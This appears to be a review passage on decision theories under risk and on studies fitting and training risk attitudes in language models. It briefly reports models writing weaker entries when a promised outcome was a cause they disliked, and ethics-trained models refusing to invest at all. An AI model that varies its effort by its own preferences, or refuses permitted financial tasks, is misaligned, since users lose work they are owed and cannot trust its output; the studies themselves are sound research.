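Hit rate and log-likelihood rank the three models differently. Cumulative prospect theory classified the most choices correctly but had the worst log-likelihood, which would happen if it gave very low probabilities to the choices it got wrong. Harrison and Swarthout write that rank-dependent utility did best on both measures, but in their own results cumulative prospect theory had the highest hit rate. They also report that two statistical tests favoured cumulative prospect theory over every rival in the pooled data. One of these, the Vuong test, is based on the difference in log-likelihood, so it should have favoured rank-dependent utility on these figures.

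The results for individuals are clearer. Harrison and Swarthout estimated each theory separately for each person and classified about 60% of the undergraduates as following rank-dependent utility and just over a quarter as following expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory was clearly better for almost nobody, partly because their procedure assigned a person to expected utility unless another theory was better by a statistically significant margin. With only 100 choices per person, the procedure could easily miss a modest advantage.

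They attribute the failure to most participants seeing through the wording. Someone who has just received $70 and faces a possible loss of $35 can work out that she will leave with at least $35. If she bases her choice on the final amount, loss aversion does not affect it. Cumulative prospect theory did better when participants had earned the money they stood to lose. This suggests that people treat a windfall and their own earnings differently, and that a reference point inferred in one setting may not apply in the other.

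The usual parameters come from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which had different weaknesses. The students were paid $25 for taking part, whatever they chose. They also saw the expected value of each gamble before answering, which may have influenced their choices.

Different theories may best describe different choices in the same dataset. In *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Harrison and Rutström (2009) used a mixture model to estimate what fraction of lottery choices each theory described best, and found support for both. When Harrison and Swarthout used the same method, rank-dependent utility accounted for 66% of choices and cumulative prospect theory for the rest. Robinson and Wang note that in each of two studies that Tversky and Kahneman used to motivate their theory, only about half of the participants violated independence. They recommend that anyone proposing a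 new theory state in advance which people and problems it is meant to cover. Otherwise, critics and defenders of the theory can both cite the finding that half of participants violated independence.

### Prediction competitions and machine-learned theories

Most of these contests share two weaknesses. The researchers fit the theories themselves, often including one they favour, and they use at most a few hundred questions. In a prediction competition, the organisers publish one set of choices and invite anyone to predict a second set, which they keep secret so that entrants cannot adjust their models to it.

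*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* describes such a competition for risky choice. The winner, BEAST-GB, gives the predictions and ingredients of a psychological model called BEAST to a machine-learning program, which learns to correct them. BEAST assumes that people combine a sense of each gamble's expected value with a few imagined outcomes, which they may generate in biased ways, for instance by looking mainly for the worst result. It does not use a utility curve or a weighting function.

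In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a data set of people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, far more than earlier studies had used. To test how much the classical theories leave out, they trained neural networks to predict these choices under progressively looser constraints. The strictest networks had to use a single utility function and the stated probabilities, as in expected utility theory, but could learn the function's shape from the data. Looser networks could also learn a probability weighting function. The loosest could use any feature of both gambles at once.

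With enough data, the less constrained networks predicted better. The largest remaining gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory allows. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that performed almost as well as the least constrained network. It mixes two utility functions and two weighting functions in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. A person may therefore look like an expected utility maximiser on some pairs and overweight small probabilities on others.

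Theory still improves predictions when data are plentiful. BEAST-GB later predicted choices in large data sets more accurately than neural networks trained only on the choices, and it also predicted well in experiments outside its training data. The hybrid starts with a rough account of people's habits, such as disliking certain losses or neglecting small differences, and uses the data to refine it, while a network trained only on choices has to learn these habits from scratch.

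## What tests on language models have found

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because they can answer thousands of lottery questions without getting tired, and researchers can directly measure the probability that some models give each answer. But most studies so far have fitted only a few formulas to choices between simple lotteries, and few have checked whether the formulas predict choices that weren't used to fit them.

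### Which formula fits their choices?

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted about ten families of utility function to the choices of six small models. Two were base models, trained only to continue text, and two were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, further trained to follow requests. The other two were a model specialised in mathematics and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The models chose between randomly generated lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer an even chance of $100 or $200, and the other a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The table shows how often the best formula for each model correctly predicted choices that were not used to fit it.

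| Model | Type | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 60% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so even the best formula is little help in predicting the reasoning model's choices. Instruction tuning seems to make models' choices easier to predict. Wang, Li and Chen also say that training on human feedback makes models harder to describe, but their evidence comes from the mathematics model and the reasoning model, whose specialised training could equally be the cause.

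A model may have a consistent attitude to risk even if these formulas fit its choices poorly. All of them use the stated probabilities without adjustment, so a model that always overweighted small chances could look erratic under every one.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, did include a weighting function. They gave seven models lotteries that Tanaka and colleagues used with people in 2010, and estimated three parameters: σ for the curvature of the value function, λ for loss aversion and γ for probability weighting. The average error in the table is the gap between the predicted and actual shares of safe choices. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the theory fits the choices than a coin toss does, on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect fit.

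| Subject | σ | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2010) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
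| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues count a fit as reliable if the error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Five of the seven models pass this lenient test. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error but also a low pseudo-R². An agent choosing almost at random would produce the same combination, because a formula that always predicts 50% would describe its choices well. The estimates of loss aversion range from 0.01, which means that losses hardly count, to 4. Values as extreme as 0.01 usually mean that the fitting procedure has reached the edge of its search range.

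The choice rule also has no adjustable temperature, so lowering σ both bends the value function more and makes choices less consistent, by shrinking the differences in value between options. A model that answered partly at random could therefore look risk-averse. Recent models also tend to calculate expected values unless instructed otherwise, but GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were prompted not to.

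Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found more support for prospect theory. Nine models chose between a sure amount and a coin toss, with gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. Some version of prospect theory fitted best for eight of them, and the fitted formulas classified between 73% and 95% of choices correctly. No formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick well.

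Prospect theory's better fit is weaker evidence of human-like preferences than it sounds. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Prospect theory fit best because it also captured exceptions to this pattern. For example, most models tended to take the sure amount when the expected values were equal. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the usual human figure of about 2.25. Every gamble offered even odds, so the experiment cannot show how the models weight a 1% or a 90% chance.

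### Reading preferences from a model's scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The chance of writing a token is proportional to exp(score / temperature). If a question has two possible answers, A and B, the chance of A rather than B therefore follows the logit choice rule, with scores in place of values.

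Buchanan and Foster use this equivalence to measure preferences. An open-weight model's internal workings are public, so a researcher can read the difference in scores from a single answer, rather than infer the difference in value from many noisy choices, as with a person. They did this for seven open-weight models. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated preferences from repeated answers.

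Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to reply with a single letter. These two numbers do not fully describe a lottery, so the experiment cannot distinguish theories that differ over the rest of its shape. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return (μ² plus the squared standard deviation) and a positive β means risk aversion.

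All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a steady portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a volatile one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Their R values are 164 and 1,044, so a model with a β of 4/880, or about 0.0045, would be indifferent between them. By the fitted formulas, Qwen3-14B, with a β of 0.0033, would choose the volatile portfolio about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-4o, with a β of about 0.007, about 30% of the time.

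Interpreting such figures requires knowing whether the preferences are consistent. The table describes the six tests that Buchanan and Foster ran, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | gives two labels for the same portfolio equal chances | 0.00–0.84 |
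| Monotonicity | prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less spread | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.12–0.92 |

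Some of these names are misleading. Completeness here means only that the model gives a valid answer, and independence of irrelevant alternatives differs from the independence axiom. None of the six tests involves mixtures of lotteries, so high scores cannot show that expected utility theory describes the models better than rival theories do.

The low reflexivity scores come from position bias. When both labels described the same portfolio, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster argue in their main text that this has no economic consequence, since the model gets the same portfolio either way, but their appendix shows that position bias can also affect choices between different portfolios. When they swapped the order of the options, the open-weight models chose the same position both times in none of the 1,260 comparisons where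 one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those where a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

Position therefore mainly affects close decisions, which matters for measurement because those decisions reveal the most about an agent's attitude to risk. The remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the two differences in scores, as Buchanan and Foster did for their estimates.

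The effect of a dominated third option is harder to remove. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on this test, which corresponds to the odds between the original two options changing by a factor of almost 6. If a model chose A over B 75% of the time, this change would raise that figure to about 94% or lower it to about 35%. A formula fitted to choices between two options may therefore fail when a dominated third is added. Expected utility, rank-dependent utility and SP/A theory with a fixed aspiration all value each lottery separately, so none of them predicts this effect.

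Rewording the question also changed the estimates. With a more compact layout, Llama-3.1-8B's β fell from 0.009 to less than 0.0002, close to risk neutrality. The β of Mistral's Ministral 3, the most risk-averse of the twelve models under the original wording, fell from 0.011 to 0.004 under both alternatives. The β of Gemma 4, a larger model from Google, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For some models, rewording changed β by a larger factor than the roughly fourfold difference between the most and least cautious models in the main experiment.

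When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before answering, the position bias grew in all four, while risk aversion rose in two and fell in the other two. Their main estimates all come from immediate, one-letter answers, so they may not apply to an AI agent that thinks at length before it acts.

### Framing, words and languages

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Kenneth Payne (2025) tested whether models take more risks when a situation is described in terms of losses. He gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 scenarios that each offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk with equal expected values.

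The effect of framing a choice in terms of gains or losses depended on the scenario. In a sports scenario, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when their team was behind, but less than 1% of the time when the score was level. In a business merger, the framing made almost no difference. In a career decision, the effect was reversed, and the models chose the safe option more often when facing losses (87% of the time) than when facing gains (42%). When Payne removed the scenarios and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

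Payne concludes that models have absorbed prospect theory from human language. The sports scenario is doubtful evidence for this, because its two versions describe different situations. In one, the score is level, while in the other the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left and the safe tactic only stops the deficit from growing by another half a point. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when far behind, whether or not losses matter more to them than equal gains. The career results are also hard to explain with a single formula for gains and losses.

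Replacing numbers with words can change the estimates too. Wang, Lin and colleagues first matched phrases such as "highly likely" to numerical probabilities for each model. They offered it a numerical chance of a prize or a "highly likely" chance of the same prize, and found the number at which it chose each equally often. When they then replaced the probabilities in their lotteries with the closest phrases, the models' choices became less consistent and the prospect theory parameters shifted. Part of the shift could come from the method, because the probabilities a model assigns to two phrases need not add up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale them before fitting the theory.

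Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to role-play survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and predict their choices between lotteries, given each person's age, gender, education, income and city. When the researchers fitted a constant relative risk aversion utility function to both sets of choices, the models' predictions were more risk-averse than the respondents' actual choices. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were further from the real answers when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. The results show that an AI system acting for a client may assume too much caution if it knows only the client's demographic details, but because the models were predicting other people's choices, we can't infer what they would choose for themselves.

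### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model's answers to one kind of question may not predict its answers to another. Marks and Vollberg asked models both to make choices and to rate how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, they often gave extreme ratings to even small amounts, and most rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. The emphasis on gains largely disappeared in the models' choices. The ratings also did not reliably explain a model's choices better than the amounts of money did, so they are a poor substitute for offering the model gambles.

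There is a larger gap between the choices models make and the effort they put in. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. These utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model and type of outcome was 0.889.

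Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. For a supposed competition, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The researchers promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

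Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models directly to make a strong effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations and produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they were capable of better work. The promised outcomes did have some effect, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

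One explanation is that the rankings only reflect how the models answer questions about rankings. Another is that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or were already trying as hard as they would for any good cause. The experiment also measures only the quality of work, so a preference might still guide other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

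Every outcome in these choices was certain, so the accuracy of 0.944 does not measure the models' attitudes to risk. Agents that rank outcomes the same way can still differ in how they gamble. Zhou and Ackerman estimate numerical utilities, but the gaps between those numbers reflect how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. Measuring attitudes to risk would require offering the models gambles over these outcomes.

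### Alignment training and caution

Some of a model's caution may be a side effect of training it to behave well. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tasks, each repeated 100 times. The models described their attitude to risk, rated it from 0 to 10, chose how much of a sum to bet, picked one of six gambles and divided money between safe and risky investments. Risk preferences varied mostly between models, and each model was fairly consistent across tasks and stakes. Models with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to be more cautious.

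Since that correlation could have many causes, Ouyang and colleagues also trained several models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour and repeated the tasks. Across five major models, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by between 2% and 8%. The effect persisted when the researchers prompted the models to take more risks. It also appeared in a practical task, where models used transcripts of earnings calls to forecast companies' investment spending. Light or moderate training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavy training made them too low.

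This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of existing models, but it doesn't show what the training changed. Some of the trained models refused to invest anything, and a model might refuse because it has learned to avoid gambling or giving financial advice, rather than because it values money differently. The betting task is also ambiguous. It offers a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet" and a 67% chance of losing the bet. If the winnings are paid on top of the returned stake, a risk-neutral agent should bet everything, because each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. If the winnings include the stake, the agent should bet nothing, because each dollar bet loses about 17 cents on average.

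Ethical training cannot be the only influence on a model's caution. OpenAI trains both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 to avoid harm, yet the newer model was closer to risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' token experiments.

### Training a chosen attitude

If ordinary training can change a model's attitude to risk by accident, developers may be able to change it on purpose. The easiest method is to ask for the change through a prompt. Wang, Li and Chen gave their six models a standard questionnaire for investors, and all six scored as average in risk tolerance. Bold prompts raised every score and cautious prompts lowered them all, with the largest changes in the two instruction-tuned models.

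Prompting was much less effective at producing a precise attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen used a target utility function to generate choices between lotteries, showed a model up to 40 of these choices, and asked it to continue in the same way. Adding more examples did not improve its predictions.

Changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, worked better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the target choice, while direct preference optimisation trains it to raise the probability of the target choice relative to the rejected one. The targets included moderate risk aversion, strong risk-seeking and a prospect theory value function. After direct preference optimisation, the models matched between 85% and 98% of held-out choices, depending on the model and the target. Predictions from the exact target function would have matched 94% to nearly 100%,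 because the target choices included some randomness.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B towards specific values of risk aversion, β. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in scores that the target β implied and trained the model to reproduce it. On new pairs, they measured a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of these estimates, but both fall outside when the intervals are calculated from their standard errors. The differences are too small to matter in practice. Training took less than an hour for one target and about two and a half hours for the other.

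A model can reach the right β and still choose inconsistently. An earlier version of the training reached the near-neutral target, but the model scored only 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on the test with a dominated third option. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favouring a label and for changing the odds when a third option appeared, and the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.95. Developers who check only the average attitude to risk could miss such faults.

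A risk attitude trained into a model may carry over only partly to other kinds of question. Wang, Li and Chen took models trained to choose between two lotteries and tested them on choices among four. Accuracy fell to between 71% and 94%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also gave the models a questionnaire about risks in everyday life. The model trained to be strongly risk-seeking became more willing to take financial risks and rated risks as less serious, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. This suggests that training on money gambles may mainly change a model's attitude to financial risk, so developers who want general caution would need to train and test for it in many settings.

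### The missing test of aspiration levels

None of these studies fits SP/A theory, or any formula with an explicit aspiration level, to a language model's choices, and perhaps nobody has yet tried. Wang, Li and Chen came closest by including Friedman-Savage utility functions in their comparison. These functions flatten, steepen and flatten again, and the steep part can act like a soft target. They were not the best fit for any of the six models tested.

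Whether language models choose according to a target deserves a proper test. Claude Opus 5 cited a target when explaining its choice in the pension-fund scenario, and the models in Payne's sports scenario gambled when their team was behind, as they would if they were trying to reach a target. But a written explanation may not reflect the cause of a choice, and the sports scenario changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of a target.

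A better experiment would keep the lotteries fixed and change only the target. The researcher might tell a model that it is choosing for a client who needs $60, then repeat the questions with a client who needs $90, and again with no stated need. Another version would mention $60 only as an irrelevant figure, such as the price of the client's last purchase, to check whether the model reacts to any number in the prompt.

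Some lotteries should have outcomes just above and just below the target. Suppose the choice is between a sure $67 and a lottery that is equally likely to pay $90 or a smaller amount. The researcher raises the smaller amount from $54 to $58 and then to $62. The table compares two agents that value money at face value, except that one adds 30 to the value of any outcome of at least $60. Both follow the logit choice rule with a temperature of 10.

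| Smaller amount | Chooses the gamble, no target | Chooses the gamble, target of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $54 | 62% | 27% |
| $58 | 67% | 31% |
| $62 | 71% | 71% |

Without a target, each extra $4 changes the share of gambles by about the same small amount, but with a target the share jumps when the smaller amount passes $60. Such a jump would be evidence of an aspiration level, but SP/A theory and expected utility theory with a step in the utility function predict it equally well. Separating the two theories requires testing mixtures of lotteries, because Lopes's product rule, unlike expected utility, can favour a coin toss between two options over either one alone.

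Cumulative prospect theory is the other main rival explanation, since an agent might treat the client's target as its reference point. The experiment should therefore include lotteries with the same chance of missing the target but very different shortfalls, such as $5 and $50. An agent that follows prospect theory would treat these shortfalls differently, unlike one that cares only about reaching the target.

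The researcher could fit each theory to choices with targets of $60 and $90, then use it to predict choices with a target of $75. The researcher should ask each question many times, in several wordings and with the options in both orders, with and without room for the model to reason. A parameter-recovery test beforehand would show whether the lotteries can measure aspiration levels.

If the stated target changed a model's choices, that would show that the model can adopt a client's goal, as any helpful assistant should. The model would show an aspiration level of its own only if its choices on the questions with no stated need jumped at the same amount across different lotteries and wordings.

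## Where two-dimensional accounts of risk attitude fail

Summarising an agent's attitude to risk with two numbers is convenient, because they take few choices to estimate and make agents easy to compare. Many investors use the mean and spread of each lottery. Rank-dependent theories use the agent's utility curvature and probability weighting, while SP/A theory uses its concern for security or potential and its aspiration level. Each approach works on some lotteries and fails on others, and the failures suggest what a better model would need.

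### Mean and spread

In the usual version of this approach, the agent scores a lottery as

μ − kσ²,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and k expresses how much the agent dislikes spread. Psychologists have used similar ideas. Lopes describes Clyde Coombs's portfolio theory, in which people compromise between a high expected value and a level of risk that each person finds ideal.

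One lottery has a 10% chance of paying $400 and otherwise pays $66.67. Another has a 10% chance of losing $200 and otherwise pays $133.33. Both have a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so an agent that considers only these two quantities must be indifferent between them. But an expected utility maximiser with u(x) = −e^(−0.01x) values the first at about $77 and the second at about $2.

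The riskless lottery and the short shot that Lopes showed to people are also mirror images with the same mean and variance, but cautious and bold participants alike preferred the riskless lottery. She points out too that adding $1 million to every prize leaves the variance unchanged, although people would find the lotteries much less risky. This is a good objection to using variance to measure perceived risk. It is a weaker objection to the scoring formula, because the extra million raises every score equally and an agent could reasonably rank the lotteries as before.

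The formula can also lead an agent to choose a dominated option. Suppose k is 0.01 and someone offers the agent a free coin toss for $300 or nothing. The mean is 150 and the variance is 22,500, so the toss scores 150 − 225 = −75. Refusing it scores zero, so the agent refuses a gamble that it cannot lose. For a general prize P, the score is

P/2 − 0.01 × P²/4,

which rises until P is $100, then falls, and becomes negative above $200. Any positive k produces the same fault at some prize.

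Replacing the variance with the standard deviation does not solve the problem. If the agent subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean, a free 10% chance of a prize P scores 0.1P − 0.15P = −0.05P, so the agent refuses the chance however large the prize is.

Buchanan and Foster's formula for language models, μ − βR, has a related limit. Since R is the average squared return, the formula is the expected value of x − βx², a utility function that eventually falls as returns rise. For the most cautious model they tested, with a β of 0.011, it peaks at a return of about 45%. The fitted formula therefore predicts that this model would choose a certain return of 40% over a certain return of 60%. This is a reason not to extrapolate the formula beyond portfolios with ordinary returns, but not an objection to using it for those portfolios.

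Defenders of mean and spread can accept all these examples and still use the method as an approximation. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion a, the certainty equivalent is roughly

μ − ½aσ².

The table compares this estimate with the true certainty equivalents of the two mirror-image lotteries at three scales, with a equal to 0.01.

| Mean and standard deviation | Estimate for both | With the large gain | With the large loss |
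|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.995 | $0.995 | $0.995 |
| $10 | $9.50 | $9.54 | $9.45 |
| $100 | $50 | $77 | $2 |

The estimate is very accurate when the stakes are small compared with the scale on which the utility function bends. For this agent, it is also exact at any scale if payoffs are normally distributed. More generally, mean and standard deviation are enough whenever every lottery on offer is a shifted or stretched copy of the same distribution, because those two numbers then identify the lottery. This is often nearly true of diversified portfolios, but not of insurance, start-ups or rare disasters.

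A modeller could add a third number, skewness, which is positive when a lottery has a few unusually high outcomes and negative when it has a few unusually low ones. Lopes notes that the economist Ole Hagen linked positive skewness with hope and negative skewness with fear. Skewness distinguishes the mirror-image lotteries but not some other pairs. For example, a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing has a mean of $100, a standard deviation of $100 and no skewness. So does a lottery with a three-in-four chance of paying $100, a one-in-eight chance of paying $300 and a one-in-eight chance of losing $100. But the coin toss cannot lose money and pays at least $100 only half the time, while the other lottery pays at least $100 seven times out of eight and loses money one time in eight. Adding more such numbers would describe each lottery more precisely, but Lopes doubts that people perceive most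 of them.

### Curvature and probability weighting

Theories that combine utility with probability weighting use all of a lottery's outcomes, but they can still assign the same value to the mirror-image lotteries. If an agent has linear utility for money and squares decumulative probabilities, the lottery with the large gain is worth 66.67 + 0.01 × 333.33 = $70 to it, and the one with the large loss is worth −200 + 0.81 × 333.33 = $70. With two outcomes, squaring the probabilities imposes the same penalty for spread whether the less likely outcome is the large gain or the large loss. Utility curvature or a differently shaped weighting function can make the two values differ.

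Targets are a harder problem. Suppose a tenant owes $100 in rent, values money at face value and adds 30 to the value of any outcome of at least $100. She can take $99 for sure or toss a fair coin that yields $100 or $90. The sure sum scores 99 and the toss scores 95 + 0.5 × 30 = 110, so she tosses the coin.

A utility function of the form x^α, with no probability weighting, predicts this choice only if α is at least 69. An agent with utility x^69 would give up a sure $100 for a one-in-500-billion-billion chance of $200. If utility is linear and the model relies on probability weighting instead, a 50% chance must have a weight of more than 0.9, which implies that the tenant would pay $90 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. She actually values that gamble at only 50 + 15 = 65 and would keep the $90. The usual smooth formulas can fit her choice near the target only by making absurd predictions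 elsewhere. Wakker's definition of rank-dependent utility rules out a jump in utility because it requires a continuous utility function.

However, expected utility theory does not require a smooth or even continuous utility function. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, keep all its axioms and add a threshold that separates success from failure. They study agents whose risk attitude reverses for lotteries with outcomes on both sides of the threshold. The tenant is one of them, so a single label such as "risk-averse" cannot describe her. A lottery that pays her $110 with probability p and $90 otherwise has an expected value of 90 + 20p dollars. When p is 40%, she prefers the lottery (a score of 110) to its expected value of $98 for sure. When p is 60%, she prefers the expected value of $102 for sure (132) to the lottery (120).

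Alaoui and Penta distinguish several such attitudes. When failure is likely enough, an agent with failure avoidance will take a risk to escape any nearby failure, however small the success it might reach, and an agent with success attachment will take a risk to reach any nearby success, however narrowly it might otherwise fail. Alaoui and Penta prove that an agent can have both attitudes only if its utility function jumps at the threshold. The S-shaped value function of prospect theory, which has a kink at the reference point, gives failure avoidance without success attachment.

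Their work also shows that one number may not be enough to measure even a single attitude. Economists often measure loss aversion by the sharpness of the kink. If nothing else changes, an agent with a sharper kink is more averse to losses but shows failure avoidance in fewer choices. Ranking agents by failure avoidance therefore also requires measures of how the utility function bends on each side of the kink.

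A flexible enough utility function can thus account for the effects of a target, but that flexibility makes the theory harder to test. Lopes calls it ad hoc to make utility steeper around a target, because a theorist can do so whenever the ordinary theory gets a choice wrong. Her criticism is fair unless the theorist uses some choices to locate the threshold, which Alaoui and Penta point out is possible, and then predicts others. A claim that utility jumps at a particular point can also fail, as it did when Diecidue and colleagues looked for a jump at zero. A theorist who then moved the jump to $10, and later to $20, would be protecting the theory from the evidence.

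Adding a jump to the utility function at this month's rent also conflicts with Wakker's aim of using one utility function in many contexts, including welfare policy, much as physicists measure the same mass in different ways. The jump belongs to the tenant's situation and disappears once she has paid.

### Security or potential, and aspiration

SP/A theory represents the situation with its own dimension, the chance of reaching an aspiration level. It then needs a rule for combining that chance with SP, and different rules can lead to opposite choices. The table compares the product rule with two others, using Lopes's example lotteries of losses and the same cautious person who hopes to lose no more than $50. The sum adds a lottery's security score to its chance of meeting that goal, and the weighted sum counts that chance twice.

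| Loss lottery | Product | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of $100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Riskless | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Short shot | 0.083 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Peaked | 0.058 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Rectangular | 0.083 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Bimodal | 0.068 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Long shot | 0 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

A person following the product rule chooses the short shot or the rectangular lottery, one using the sum takes the sure loss, and one using the weighted sum takes the long shot. With these scores, an additive agent never likes the rectangular or bimodal lottery best, whatever weight it puts on the chance of success. This favours the product rule, because Lopes's cautious participants liked the middle of the range best, but the result depends on the scores she invented.

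The product rule breaks the independence axiom. It also gives a score of zero to three very different options: a sure loss of $100, a lottery that always loses at least $70, and a lottery that could lose nothing or $439.

A single aspiration level cannot represent both survival and success, whatever the combination rule. For example, a woman might need $50 to keep her room and $150 to enrol on a course. The table shows three options, with SP calculated from squared probabilities.

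| Option | SP | Chance of at least $50 | Chance of at least $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for sure | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Even chance of $150 or $50 | 75 | 100% | 50% |
| 75% chance of $150, otherwise nothing | 84.4 | 75% | 75% |

The even chance of $150 or $50 is a sensible choice for her, since it guarantees the room and gives her some hope of the course, but no single aspiration level would lead her to choose it. If the level is $100 or less, the sure $100 has a higher SP and at least as good a chance of success. If it is between $100 and $150, the 75% chance of $150 is better on both measures. If it is above $150, no option can reach it and the sure $100 has the highest SP. This holds whether the two measures are added, multiplied or combined by any other rule that rewards a higher SP and a better chance of success.

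A utility function with two steps does better. If she adds 200 for reaching $50 and another 60 for reaching $150, the sure sum scores 300, the even chance 330 and the 75% chance 307.5. A defender of SP/A theory could similarly add a second aspiration level, but the analyst would then have to estimate where both levels lie and how much each matters.

With a sharp aspiration level, a one-cent difference can also decide a choice. Under the product rule with an aspiration of $100, a sure $100 scores 100 and a sure $99.99 scores zero. The modeller can remove this jump by letting satisfaction rise linearly from 0 at $90 to 1 at $110, so that $100 scores 100 × 0.5 = 50 and $99.99 scores just under 50. But the modeller then has to estimate the width of that range as well.

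### How a moving aspiration produces a cycle

People's aspirations often depend on the options in front of them, and Lopes observed that sure things have an especially strong influence. A natural way to formalise this is to set the aspiration at the highest amount that any option on the menu guarantees. Suppose an agent does so and scores each option by its mean times its chance of reaching the aspiration. It faces three options:

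- X pays $100 for sure.
- Y has an even chance of $70 or $150, with a mean of $110.
- Z has a 60% chance of $300 and otherwise pays nothing, with a mean of $180.

The table shows what happens when the agent compares them in pairs.

| Menu | Aspiration | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | $100 | X: 100 × 1 = 100; Y: 110 × 0.5 = 55 | X |
| Y and Z | $70 | Y: 110 × 1 = 110; Z: 180 × 0.6 = 108 | Y |
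| Z and X | $100 | Z: 180 × 0.6 = 108; X: 100 × 1 = 100 | Z |

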